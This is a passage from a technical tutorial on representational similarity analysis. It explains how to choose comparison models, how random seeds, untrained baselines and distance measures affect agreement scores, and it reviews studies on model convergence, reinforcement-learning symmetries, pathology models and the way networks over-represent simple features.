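The products sum to 25.5, and 25.5 / √(285.5 × 133.5) = 0.13.

If the researcher deliberately swaps the labels "dog" and "cat" in B, its correlation with A rises from 0.77 to 0.90, so the original score is poor evidence that A and B represent dogs and cats similarly. Eight labellings of B, including the correct one, keep the two categories intact. Their average correlation with A is 0.74, and three of them correlate with A more strongly than the correct one does.

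Six pairs are enough to illustrate this argument but too few to prove it. Leaving out cat–truck changes the partial correlation from 0.13 to −0.39, while leaving out dog–truck changes it to 0.58. Models A and B do both separate animals from vehicles, so the partial correlation doesn't show that their agreement is spurious. The example contradicts only the stronger claim that they also agree about the individual stimuli.

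Researchers use partial correlations in the same way on real data. *How face perception unfolds over time* compared MEG responses to 80 face images with four category models, for familiarity, gender, age and identity. These models overlap, because two faces of different gender always belong to different people. The analysis therefore tested each model while controlling for the other three, and also for a matrix from an early layer of a face-recognition network, which represented simple image features. Such a correction removes only what the extra matrix captures, so if the matrix represents simple image features poorly, some of their influence remains in the score.

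### What each kind of comparison model allows

*Representational similarity analysis*, the paper that introduced the method, compared fMRI responses from early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, with several computational models "spanning a wide range of complexities". It computed the dissimilarity between each pair of matrices, whether from a brain region or a model, and drew a map in which similar matrices lie close together. Two regions and ten models, for instance, would give 66 pairs to compare. Such a map can show that a region is close to the model of interest but just as close to a much simpler one.

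Different comparison models answer different questions.

| Comparison model | Informative result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, untrained | The trained network scores higher | Training contributed to the agreement |
| Same training, other seeds | All instances score about the same | The score describes the training procedure, not one lucky run |
| Simple baseline, such as pixels, word overlap or category labels | The network scores higher, and agreement remains after partialling out the baseline | The agreement goes beyond that property |
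| Another architecture or training objective | The scores differ by more than they do between seeds | The ingredient that changed affects the agreement |
| Models known to have or lack the property in question | Models with the property score higher | The property contributes to the agreement |

Simple baselines are easy to build. For images, the researcher can compute distances directly between the lists of pixel values. For sentences, the distance can be one minus the share of words that two sentences have in common. Even cruder baselines can be hard to beat. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared small vision networks with fMRI responses to 720 photographs in three people. The best network correlated with V1 at 0.053, while a model that contained only one number per image, its luminance, reached 0.054.

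Models known to have or lack a property take the most work, because the researcher usually has to train them. In the earlier example of animals on grass and tools on a white table, the researcher could train one network on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, so that the background is useless for the task, and a second network on backgrounds with the objects cut out. If a third network's geometry for these images matches the second network's much better than the first's, it probably depends on the background.

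All these conclusions require that the models differ in only one respect, and it is easy to overlook a second difference. Leutenegger compared networks trained with four learning rules to an untrained network. With two of the rules, the networks started from random weights about 2.4 times as large as those of the untrained network, so any difference from the untrained network could come from the learning or from the scale of the starting weights. The untrained network was a proper control only for the other two rules.

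### Networks that differ only in their seed

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much the random seed alone affects a network's representations. They trained ten instances of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The instances saw the same images in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were nearly identical, between 84.4% and 85.9%. The researchers then computed each layer's dissimilarity matrix for 1,000 test images, 100 per category, and compared the matrices for all 45 pairs of instances using shared variance, the square of the Pearson correlation.

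In the first layer, the ten instances had almost the same geometry. Agreement fell gradually with depth, to an average shared variance of 44% in the last layer. The decline was smaller in a second architecture, All-CNN-7, and in AlexNet, which the team trained ten times on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network and layer | Shared variance | Equivalent correlation |
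|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C, last layer | 44% | 0.66 |
| All-CNN-7, lowest value | 71% | 0.84 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 62% | 0.79 |
| AlexNet, penultimate layer | 84% | 0.92 |

These values depend partly on the distance formula. With Euclidean distance instead of correlation distance, the last layer of All-CNN-C had a shared variance of 74%. The decline with depth appeared with every formula tested.

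Most of the disagreement lay within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the patterns within each category and compared only the ten averages, the shared variance in the last layer was 88%. Averaging over random groups of images gave lower values, so averaging alone did not produce the agreement. Networks trained from different seeds therefore arrange the categories in much the same way but arrange the images within each category differently. This is possible because the training objective rewards a network for separating the categories, not for placing one cat nearer to another.

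Agreement between instances in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the training images and fell as accuracy rose. Even at the best setting, dropout during training raised the shared variance only from 44% to about 65%. Changing the seed had about as large an effect as training on entirely different images of the same categories.

A study that compares only one trained network with a brain could get a high or low score partly by chance. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating network instances like experimental participants and drawing conclusions from groups of them. They tested image classifiers that are small by current standards, so the percentages they report may not carry over to other models, but the same check can be run on any model that is practical to train repeatedly.

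*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) applies this advice to language models. It trains ten instances for each of three objectives, repeats the whole-brain comparison for every instance, and tests whether brain maps from the same objective resemble each other more than maps from different objectives. The 45 pairs of instances, like the entries of a dissimilarity matrix, are not independent, and the paper's statistics account for this.

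Results from an untrained network can depend on its random seed. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) repeated its comparison of pretrained and random networks with three further seeds, and the gap between the two was larger overall than the variation between seeds. That variation was small for a vision transformer but larger for two convolutional architectures, so a single untrained network would have been a less reliable control for the convolutional networks.

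Different models usually differ more than copies of one model trained from different seeds. In the conference abstract *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations*, Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026) propose counting a difference between models only if it exceeds a baseline of incidental variation. They altered images slightly, in ways that barely affected accuracy, and measured how much this changed the matrices of 19 vision models. The choice of model accounted for 96.5% of the variance in these changes, and the choice of images and alterations accounted for the rest. They attribute this to architecture, but their set includes CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, so differences in training probably also contribute.

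### Untrained, trained and fitted networks

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) asked how much of a network's match with the brain comes from its architecture, its training, and fitting it to the brain data. They used nine architectures with between 8 and 201 layers, and fMRI responses from the IT of 24 people looking at 62 images of faces, objects and places. For each architecture they tested a network trained on ImageNet and an untrained one, whose random weights had the same mean and spread in each layer as the trained weights.

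To fit each layer, Storrs and colleagues found the 100 principal components that captured most of the variation in its responses to 3,020 separate photographs. They computed a dissimilarity matrix from each component and looked for the non-negative weights with which the 100 matrices best predicted the brain's matrix. They then combined the layers using a second set of weights, as they also did for the networks they call unfitted. They cross-validated all the weights across people and images.

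The table gives the average share of the explainable variance in human IT. Explainable variance is what remains for a model to explain after accounting for noise and differences between people.

| | Features not fitted | Features fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% or 21% (the paper gives both) | 48% |

An untrained network with fitted features matched the brain data about as well as a trained network without fitting, so readers might credit training with the whole match if the comparison left out untrained networks. Training and fitting together improved the match by more than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that training produces useful features but not in the proportions found in the brain.

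Fitting also changed the ranking of the models. MobileNet had the lowest score of the nine when untrained and unfitted, and the highest when trained and fitted. Among the trained but unfitted networks, 8 of the 36 pairs differed by more than individual people do, but none did after fitting. A researcher who tested only one of these networks could have reported a good match and attributed it to that network's design, even though the other eight would have matched about as well.

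The same networks also matched V1 once Storrs and colleagues fitted them to it, although the geometries of V1 and IT are quite different. A fitted match is therefore better evidence that a network contains features from which a region's geometry can be assembled than that the network is organised like that region. Storrs and colleagues had only one trained instance of each architecture, so, as they acknowledge, they could not separate the effect of architecture from that of the random seed.

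Leutenegger's more recent comparison shows how fragile the contrast between trained and untrained networks can be. All the networks had the same small architecture, with five seeds per condition. In V1, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the network with standard training (backpropagation) scored 0.022, so training seemed to make the match worse. But the trained networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, and the test images were 224 pixels wide. The difference disappeared when the test images were also 32 pixels wide. According to a revision note, rescaling every unit to the same variance reverses the V1 result by a small margin, while using Euclidean distance preserves it. In the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region, the trained network still scored higher after the rescaling, but the scores were tiny (0.008 for the trained network and −0.003 for the untrained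 one).

The representations of untrained language models can also be surprisingly similar to one another. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) computed linear CKA between 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for versions with random weights. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture, and that training makes the models' representations less similar.

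Part of the 0.864 may come from CKA's bias when there are few stimuli and many units. Their formula does not correct for this bias, and by the approximation given earlier, pure noise in layers of 3,000 units would score about 0.79 on 800 problems. However, they also measured the overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbours, which this bias barely affects, and the untrained models again scored higher than the trained ones (0.592 against 0.435, with chance below 0.01).

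Untrained models can score highly for a different reason than trained models do, so a high score for untrained models doesn't show that the agreement between trained models comes from the architecture. The untrained models' matrices might reflect which words a problem contains, and the trained models' matrices its subject. Partialling the untrained models' matrices out of the trained comparison would help to distinguish these two explanations. Trained networks can also be more alike than untrained ones. Mehrer and colleagues cite earlier work with CKA that found this for image classifiers.

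### Do large models converge on one geometry?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Text and images would be two kinds of shadow, and the shared representation would reflect the world that casts them.

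Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. A vision model received the images and a language model received the captions. For each image–caption pair *i*, they found the *k* = 10 nearest neighbours in each model and computed the overlap,

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |neighbours of *i* in model 1 ∩ neighbours of *i* in model 2| / *k*.

Language models that performed better overlapped more with vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) later reported that vision and language models share semantic distinctions that also match human judgements.

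Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that larger models can score higher without being more alike. The bias of CKA grows with layer width, and the inflation from searching for the best layer grows with depth. Their remedy is to shuffle the stimuli in one model many times and repeat the whole analysis, including the search over layers. If *c* is a value that shuffled data rarely exceed, a raw score *s* becomes

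(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if *s* is below *c*.

The correction can reverse the order of two models. For example, a large model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets a corrected score of 0.20, while a small model with a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.50.

Layer width affects RSA less than CKA. With a Pearson or Spearman comparator, the average score over all possible shuffles is exactly zero, because shuffling gives every pair of stimuli the same average distance. Searching over layers still inflates RSA scores. Gröger and colleagues found that, after calibration, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA but remained for the overlap of nearest neighbours. They propose that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

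Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models converge in any detail even on which items are neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and may not be very similar to it. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of this size, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, staying at 1% of it, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable.

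The original test was also repeated with newer language models, using 55 models in all. On reasoning benchmarks, the recent models did not continue the upward trend. On two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued when similarity was measured with nearest neighbours, but not with calibrated RSA or CKA.

Koepke and colleagues' RSA results are especially useful because their study included comparison models from the same modality. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two good vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA. When they kept only the three strongest directions of variation, which dominate CKA, the RSA score was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

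They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. However, among photographs of the same class, the RSA score between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the score between vision models, a higher share than for the whole set. This result fits their conclusion less well, so the two kinds of model may differ in more than fine detail.

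*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests confuse whether a measure is local or global with whether it requires the distances to agree. The paper adds a global measure that ignores the size of the distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models' trees share. In the toy example, both trees contain dog–cat and car–truck, but A's third link is cat–car and B's is dog–car, so two of the three links match.

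By this measure, vision and language models agreed more as they became more capable, even after calibration. The trend flattened as You et al. required closer agreement in the distances. But their stricter settings are very demanding. Under the middle setting, a shared link gets almost no credit if its length differs by 10% between the models, and few independently trained models could pass such a test.

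The newest evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which finds, for each word or image class, the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. After a rotation, these directions approximately matched between vision and language models. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to one region of an image changed what a vision–language model reported there, so the match is more than a correlation. But a vision–language model has also learned from text, and the result concerns directions for words, not the distances between stimuli that RSA compares.

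Overall, the evidence supports convergence on broad categories and on which items are related. It is much weaker for convergence on the complete set of distances that RSA scores.

### What convergence would do to the value of a match

If all capable models had the same geometry, a brain region that matched one would match them all. The match would show that the region resembles whatever these models have in common, but it would not support any claim about a particular architecture or objective. After fitting, the nine networks that Storrs and colleagues tested were already close to this case.

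In fMRI data from eight people, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that models that agree more with other models also tend to match a body-selective visual region better. A high brain score may therefore show only that a model is typical. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a test of whether brains share the representation common to models. If they do, the factors that supposedly drive convergence among models, such as model size and a broader range of training tasks, should also improve the match with brain data.

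Near-convergence leaves more room for differences than one might expect. Suppose model 1 correlates at *s* with a brain region and at *r* with model 2. Model 2's correlation with the region must then lie within

*rs* ± √[(1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)].

For *s* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.95, this range runs from −0.01 to 0.58. Even for *r* = 0.99, it runs from 0.16 to 0.43. Real models will usually fall well inside these extremes, but two nearly identical models can still differ in how well they match a brain.

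To tell models apart, a researcher needs stimuli that the models represent differently, and a random set of photographs may contain few of these. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) places many models in a common space and measures how tightly their patterns cluster for each stimulus. The researcher can then use the stimuli with scattered patterns to distinguish the models, since those with tightly clustered patterns mainly test what all the models share.

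### When the set is large enough

The choice of comparison models depends on the claim being tested, so no fixed number is enough for every study. For example, a researcher might claim that learning to recognise objects brings a network's geometry closer to that of IT. The match might instead come from the architecture, exposure to natural images without labels, simple image properties, or chance effects of the random seed. The set should include untrained networks, the same architecture trained on the same images without labels, pixel and luminance baselines, and several seeds of every trained and untrained network. The set is varied enough when, for every serious rival explanation, it includes a model that has the rival cause but not the claimed one.

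The number of seeds needed depends on how much the scores vary across seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.02, an observed difference of 0.02 between two objectives gives *t* = 1.6 with five seeds each, below the threshold of 2.3 for significance at the 5% level. With ten seeds each, *t* is 2.2 and the threshold is 2.1. The test generalises to new seeds of the same networks, but not to other architectures, however many seeds are used.

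Claims about trends across architectures need many more models than most studies have. Storrs and colleagues found no significant relation between a network's accuracy and its match with IT, but they compared nine networks. With that number, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relation. Several sizes of one model family also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share most of their design and training data.

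Researchers can check their choice of models by repeating the analysis with one model, or one whole family, left out at a time. If the conclusion changes, it depends on that model or family, and the researcher should add others of the same kind. Some of the necessary models will be too expensive to train, such as new seeds of a large language model. The researcher should then make a narrower claim, for example that this particular model agrees with the brain better than the listed baselines do, without attributing the advantage to its training objective.

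## Checking what a model has learned by comparing it with other models

RSA can test a specific claim about a trained model, such as the claim that a maze-solving network treats mirror-image positions alike. The test needs comparison models and a precise statement of what the claim predicts.

### The steps of the check

1. State the property precisely enough to say which stimuli share it. "The network understands the maze" predicts nothing about distances, but "the network treats mirror-image positions alike" does.
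2. Write down the matrix that the property predicts. For a yes-or-no property, this can be 0 for pairs that share it and 1 for all other pairs.
3. Write down the matrices that rival properties predict, and choose stimuli for which these matrices differ. The researcher can correlate the predicted matrices with one another before running any model.
4. Score the model's matrix against each predicted matrix, then do the same for the comparison models.
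5. Confirm the result by altering the relevant activity and observing the model's behaviour, or by finding a task on which models with and without the property should perform differently.

Halvagal and colleagues use a grid of four squares to explain two properties that are easy to confuse. An agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right. The other two squares are mirror images of each other, but the agent must move right from the top left and up from the bottom right. If its first move from the start is also up, the two properties make these predictions:

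| Pair of squares | Mirror symmetry | Same best move |
|---|---|---|
| top left, bottom right | 0 | 1 |
| start, top left | 1 | 1 |
| start, bottom right | 1 | 0 |

The two columns correlate at −0.5, so no network's matrix can correlate above 0.5 with both. If the columns correlated at 0.95, a high score for one property would be almost equally good evidence for the other.

A property that few pairs share needs special care in step 4. The Pearson correlation between a yes-or-no matrix and a model's matrix is

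*r* = (*D*/*σ*) × √[*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the proportion of pairs that share the property, *D* is how much farther apart the other pairs are on average, and *σ* is the standard deviation of all the distances. The square root is 0.5 if half the pairs share the property but only 0.1 if 1% of them do. A rare property can therefore have a low score even though it strongly affects the distances. Comparing the average distances directly avoids this problem.

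### Which symmetries do reinforcement-learning networks learn?

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards which actions to take. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the future reward of each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and uses an estimate of future reward only to make this learning more stable. Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with each method on a maze that requires six two-way choices to reach the goal. The networks had the same layers up to the output and received the same images, and both learned to solve the maze.

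The researchers tested two groupings of the positions. They count two positions as symmetric if some relabelling *g* of the positions and actions maps one onto the other and leaves the task unchanged:

*P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *P*(*gs*, *ga*, *gs*′) and *R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*gs*, *ga*).

Here *P* is the probability that action *a* leads from position *s* to *s*′, and *R* is the reward. The rival grouping puts together all positions with the same best action. For each grouping, the average cosine similarity over the matching pairs was compared with the average over all pairs, both before and after training.

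After training, the DQN network had similar patterns for symmetric positions but not for positions that shared a best action. The PPO network showed the opposite. Comparing averages was a sensible choice because only 2.4% of pairs were symmetric, whereas 30% shared a best action. By the formula above, the same difference in distance would have given a correlation three times as high for shared best actions as for symmetry.

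Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which accounts for a slight rise in similarity among same-action pairs in the DQN network. But only 5% of the same-action pairs were symmetric, so symmetry can't explain the PPO network's pattern.

DQN also learns from a store of past experience, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy does. Halvagal and colleagues therefore added Deep SARSA, which estimates future reward like DQN but collects data like PPO. On a smaller maze, with the other two networks retrained for comparison, the SARSA network's geometry resembled DQN's, so the learning objective is a more likely cause of the difference in geometry between DQN and PPO than the source of the data.

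The DQN network may have learned only how far each position is from the goal, and nothing about symmetry as such, but the study does not test this possibility. The maze gives a reward only at the goal, so a position's expected reward depends on its distance from the goal. Halvagal and colleagues say that, in this maze, grouping positions by expected reward gives the same groups as grouping them by symmetry. Separating the two explanations would require positions that are equally far from the goal but not symmetric.

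The same contrast between the methods appeared in two games, but it was weaker. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both networks had similar patterns for states that led to the same action, but only DQN showed increased similarity between mirror-image states. In Pong, the similarity between mirror-image states was only slightly higher in DQN than in the other network.

The team also gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a text description of a smaller maze, either as a shuffled list of connections or as a tree drawn in text characters. With both descriptions, the model had similar patterns for positions with the same best action. With the drawn tree, but not the list, it also had more similar patterns for symmetric positions than for other positions at the same depth. If the team had not controlled for depth, both descriptions might have seemed to produce this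 symmetry.

As a behavioural test, Halvagal and colleagues trained networks on one Atari game and then on another, using Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. They expected DQN to benefit more than PPO because all three games have a mirror symmetry. Pretraining raised DQN's final score in five of the six combinations and PPO's in one. However, each condition had only three seeds, and four of DQN's five gains were smaller than the standard deviation of its score without pretraining. DQN's score on Pong fell by half after pretraining on Space Invaders, which the researchers link to Pong's symmetry running in a different direction. They describe the evidence as correlational and suggest a stronger test: training PPO with an added objective that makes its representations of symmetric positions similar, then checking whether it transfers better.

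### Comparing six pathology models

In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) compared six networks that turn microscope images of stained tissue into activity patterns. Doctors and researchers can train small classifiers on these patterns, for instance to identify a tumour type. Three of the networks learned from images alone and three from images with captions. Mishra and Lotter used DINOv2, a network trained on ordinary photographs, as the comparison model.

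The images were 50,000 small patches, 50 from each of 1,000 slides, with 250 slides for each of four cancers. Mishra and Lotter divided the patches into five batches because a single matrix would have had 1.25 billion distinct entries. They computed Euclidean distances and compared the models' matrices with Spearman's correlation.

They then tested two ways of grouping the patches, by slide and by disease. Their measure, Cliff's delta, compares every distance within a group with every distance between groups. It is the proportion of comparisons in which the distance between groups is larger, minus the proportion in which it is smaller. For the disease measure, they left out pairs of patches from the same slide, since these also share a disease.

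| Model | Learned from | Average agreement with the other five | Same slide | Same disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2 | images | 0.421 | 0.751 | 0.144 |
| Virchow2 | images | 0.419 | 0.615 | 0.120 |
| Prov-GigaPath | images | 0.523 | 0.762 | 0.138 |
| CONCH | images and text | 0.463 | 0.596 | 0.135 |
| PLIP | images and text | 0.448 | 0.700 | 0.152 |
| KEEP | images and text | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.210 |
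| DINOv2 | photographs | – | 0.367 | 0.066 |

Models trained with the same method didn't always have similar geometry. UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, both trained with DINOv2, had the highest agreement of any pair (0.555). Virchow2 was also trained with DINOv2, but among the pathology models it agreed least with UNI2. The models also differ in size and training data, so the study can't show which difference matters.

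The slide affected the models' representations much more than the disease did. Prov-GigaPath's value of 0.762 means that two patches from different slides were farther apart than two patches from the same slide about 88% of the time. For diseases, KEEP's value of 0.210 means that the equivalent comparison held about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The DINOv2 baseline, which had no training in pathology, also grouped patches by slide, but all six pathology models did so more strongly.

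Some of this grouping is legitimate, because tissue from the same patient shares features, but some comes from staining, which varies between laboratories. When Mishra and Lotter adjusted the images to a standard stain, the slide effect fell by between 5.5% (CONCH) and 20.5% (PLIP). The disease effect fell less in absolute terms but by a larger proportion in every pathology model, so the adjustment may also have removed differences that help distinguish diseases.

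The models could still have learned about disease even though the disease effect was weak. Other studies have trained accurate tumour classifiers on activity patterns from such models. Mishra and Lotter point out that some combinations of features can stay stable across slides of one disease while most of the activity varies for other reasons.

### Finding the stimuli on which two models differ

An agreement score of 0.42 doesn't reveal which images two models represent differently. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, propose a method, RDX, that finds groups of images which one model places close together and the other does not. It has four steps:

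1. In each model, rank all the other images by their distance from image *i*. Let *a* be the rank of image *j* in model A, and *b* its rank in model B.
2. Compute *G* = tanh[γ(*a* − *b*)/min(*a*, *b*)], which is negative if *j* is closer to *i* in model A. The function tanh keeps *G* between −1 and 1, and γ sets how quickly it approaches those limits.
3. Convert *G* into an affinity, exp(−β*G*), average the values for the two directions (*i* to *j* and *j* to *i*), and sort the images into clusters with high affinity. A higher β gives more weight to large disagreements.
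4. Discard the cluster with the lowest average affinity, where the models mostly agree, and display 9 to 25 images from each of the others.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among close neighbours. Ranks of 1 and 101 give −100 before γ and tanh, whereas ranks of 500 and 600 give −0.2. In toy models A and B, the ranks differ only for the two vehicles, whose second-nearest neighbour is the cat in A and the dog in B. RDX would therefore show that the cat and the vehicles are closer in A than in B, which the correlation of 0.77 between the models does not show.

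The researcher can also first apply a linear map to one model's representations to maximise their CKA with the other's. The remaining differences are those the map could not remove.

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RDX on differences they had created. They trained two networks on upright and upside-down digits, one with the same label for both versions of a digit and one with separate labels. RDX showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down digits more. In another test, each bird photograph had scores for 112 features, and the researchers deleted the score for spotted wings from one copy of the data. RDX displayed a group of birds with spotted wings from the complete copy and a mixture of spotted and plain wings from the reduced one. A standard method that analyses each model separately produced groups that looked the same for both copies and were unrelated to spots.

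These tests are more convincing than the method's numerical score, which counts how many displayed pairs are closer in one model than in the other. RDX outperformed all the alternatives on this score, but it selects images by almost the same criterion that the score measures. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two methods with equal scores can display quite different things. They also found that only some of the differences between two models of maple species corresponded to differences in classification. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) uses the first two steps of RDX to focus a network's training on examples that it represents differently from the network it is learning to imitate.

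An earlier method from the same team asks whether one model can reproduce the individual visual concepts of another. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (RSVC), cut the images of one class into patches and factorise each model's activity as

activity ≈ *UW*.

Each of the ten rows of *W* is a pattern treated as a concept, and *U* holds the strength of each concept in each patch. A regression then predicts the concept strengths in model 1 from the activity of model 2. For each concept, the correlation between predicted and actual strengths on new images is that concept's similarity score. To see what a poorly predicted concept is about, the researcher looks at the patches where the prediction was much too low or too high.

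RSVC also includes an intervention in which the researcher replaces one concept's strengths in model 1 with the values predicted from model 2, reconstructs the activity and checks whether model 1's output changes. Worse predictions changed the output more when the concept was important to the model's decisions, but even bad predictions had little effect when it was unimportant.

In the main validation, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks on bird photographs, some of which contained a small pink square. The square appeared on 70% of the images of one duck species in the first network's training data and on half the images of every species in the second's, so it could help only the first network identify a species. The first network's concept for the square had a similarity of about zero with the second network, although two other concepts for the same species had high similarity.

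To measure how much the score depends on the seed, they also compared two copies of a pretrained network that differed only in the seed used for further training on birds. The copies had an average concept similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for networks with different pretraining.

RDX and RSVC have been tested only on vision models, and both rely on people to interpret the displayed images. Both can also miss weakly represented features. RDX starts from distances, and these features contribute little to them. RSVC can give a weak concept a fair score once the concept has been found, but its factorisation favours patterns that account for a lot of the activity.

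### A feature too small to affect the score

Suppose a model has two units. The topic of a text shifts the first unit by 10, and a hidden feature shifts the second by 1. The four combinations of topic and hidden feature give the patterns (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). The next table compares the squared distances in this model with those in a copy that lacks the hidden feature.

| The two texts differ in | Number of pairs | Original model | Hidden feature deleted |
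|---|---|---|---|
| hidden feature only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| topic only | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| both | 2 | 101 | 100 |

The two models' matrices correlate at 0.99996. A linear readout recovers the hidden feature perfectly from the original model by checking whether the second unit is above 0.5, but no readout can do better than chance on the copy. A researcher who relied on the correlation would conclude that the two models had learned the same thing.

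The original model also fails the check for the hidden feature. The feature predicts a distance of 0 for the two pairs that differ only in topic and 1 for the other four. These predicted distances correlate with the original model's distances at −0.49, because topic contributes the largest part of the model's distances and the predictions from topic and from the hidden feature correlate at −0.5.

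Spearman's correlation between the original and the copy is lower, at 0.87, because 100 and 101 have different ranks. The lower correlation helps detect the hidden feature only because nothing else varies in the example. If the texts also differed in length or style, those differences could easily change the ranks more than the hidden feature does.

### Why networks represent simple features more strongly

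In a trained network, one feature can explain much more of the variance in activity than another, even when the network has learned both equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new lists. In the last layer before the output, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

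This imbalance arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. Training them on the hard feature beforehand reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The rest comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every combination of its four inputs, the imbalance disappeared.

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. For example, the "exclusive or" function is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might use a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", then subtract the second from the first. Another might use a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second", then add them.

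| Pair of inputs | Squared distance, first network | Squared distance, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00, 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01, 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 01, 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 11 | 1 | 1 |

The two networks give the same answer to every input, but their matrices correlate at −1.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they compared trained networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature with networks that had learned only one, using five networks for each combination. In RSA, networks with both features looked very similar to those with only the easy feature and very different from those with only the hard one. Networks that had learned only the hard feature weren't particularly similar even to one another. In another test with several features per network, networks trained on hard features were less similar to each other than to networks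 trained on easier features of the same inputs.

The imbalance doesn't always favour the simplest feature, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction for simplicity. Features present in 10% of training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers, the features the model had to report first usually explained more variance near the output. In one experiment with images of coloured shapes, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, whose layers have shortcut connections, instead represented shape most strongly, although shape was the slowest feature to learn.

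Lampinen and colleagues accept that the imbalance reflects real differences in how networks compute the features, which could be a reason not to call it "bias." But they argue that a researcher who treats variance as a measure of importance still reaches a biased conclusion. They also say that the strongly represented features do matter. Networks with both features resemble those with only the easy one because they share a computation.

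### How to find small features

If the researcher knows which feature to look for, several methods can detect it. They give these results for the two-unit example:

| Method | Original model | Hidden feature deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the hidden feature's matrix | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Squared distance between texts with the same topic | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of the hidden feature's matrix, fitted together with the topic's | 1 | 0 |
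| Accuracy of a linear readout | 100% | 50% |

The simplest remedy is to choose stimuli that suit the feature being studied. For example, if all the texts have the same topic, topic contributes nothing to the distances. A real experiment needs many such texts, without confounds such as length.

A researcher can separate the features without new stimuli by fitting the predicted matrices together. The original matrix is exactly 100 times the topic's matrix plus 1 times the hidden feature's matrix, so the fit recovers both contributions. With real models, unmodelled differences among the stimuli can hide a contribution this small, so the researcher should compare the hidden feature's weight with its values in models trained with other seeds and in models known to lack the feature.

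The activity itself can also be reweighted. Rescaling both units to the same variance lowers the correlation between the original and the copy that has only the topic from 0.99996 to 0.5. Rescaling works here because the hidden feature has its own unit. However, Lampinen and colleagues note that all but two dimensions of the layer they studied must be irrelevant to the network's two answers, so an analysis that ignores variance would mostly compare irrelevant activity. They found similar biases with cosine similarity, and doubt that changing the measure alone will solve the problem.

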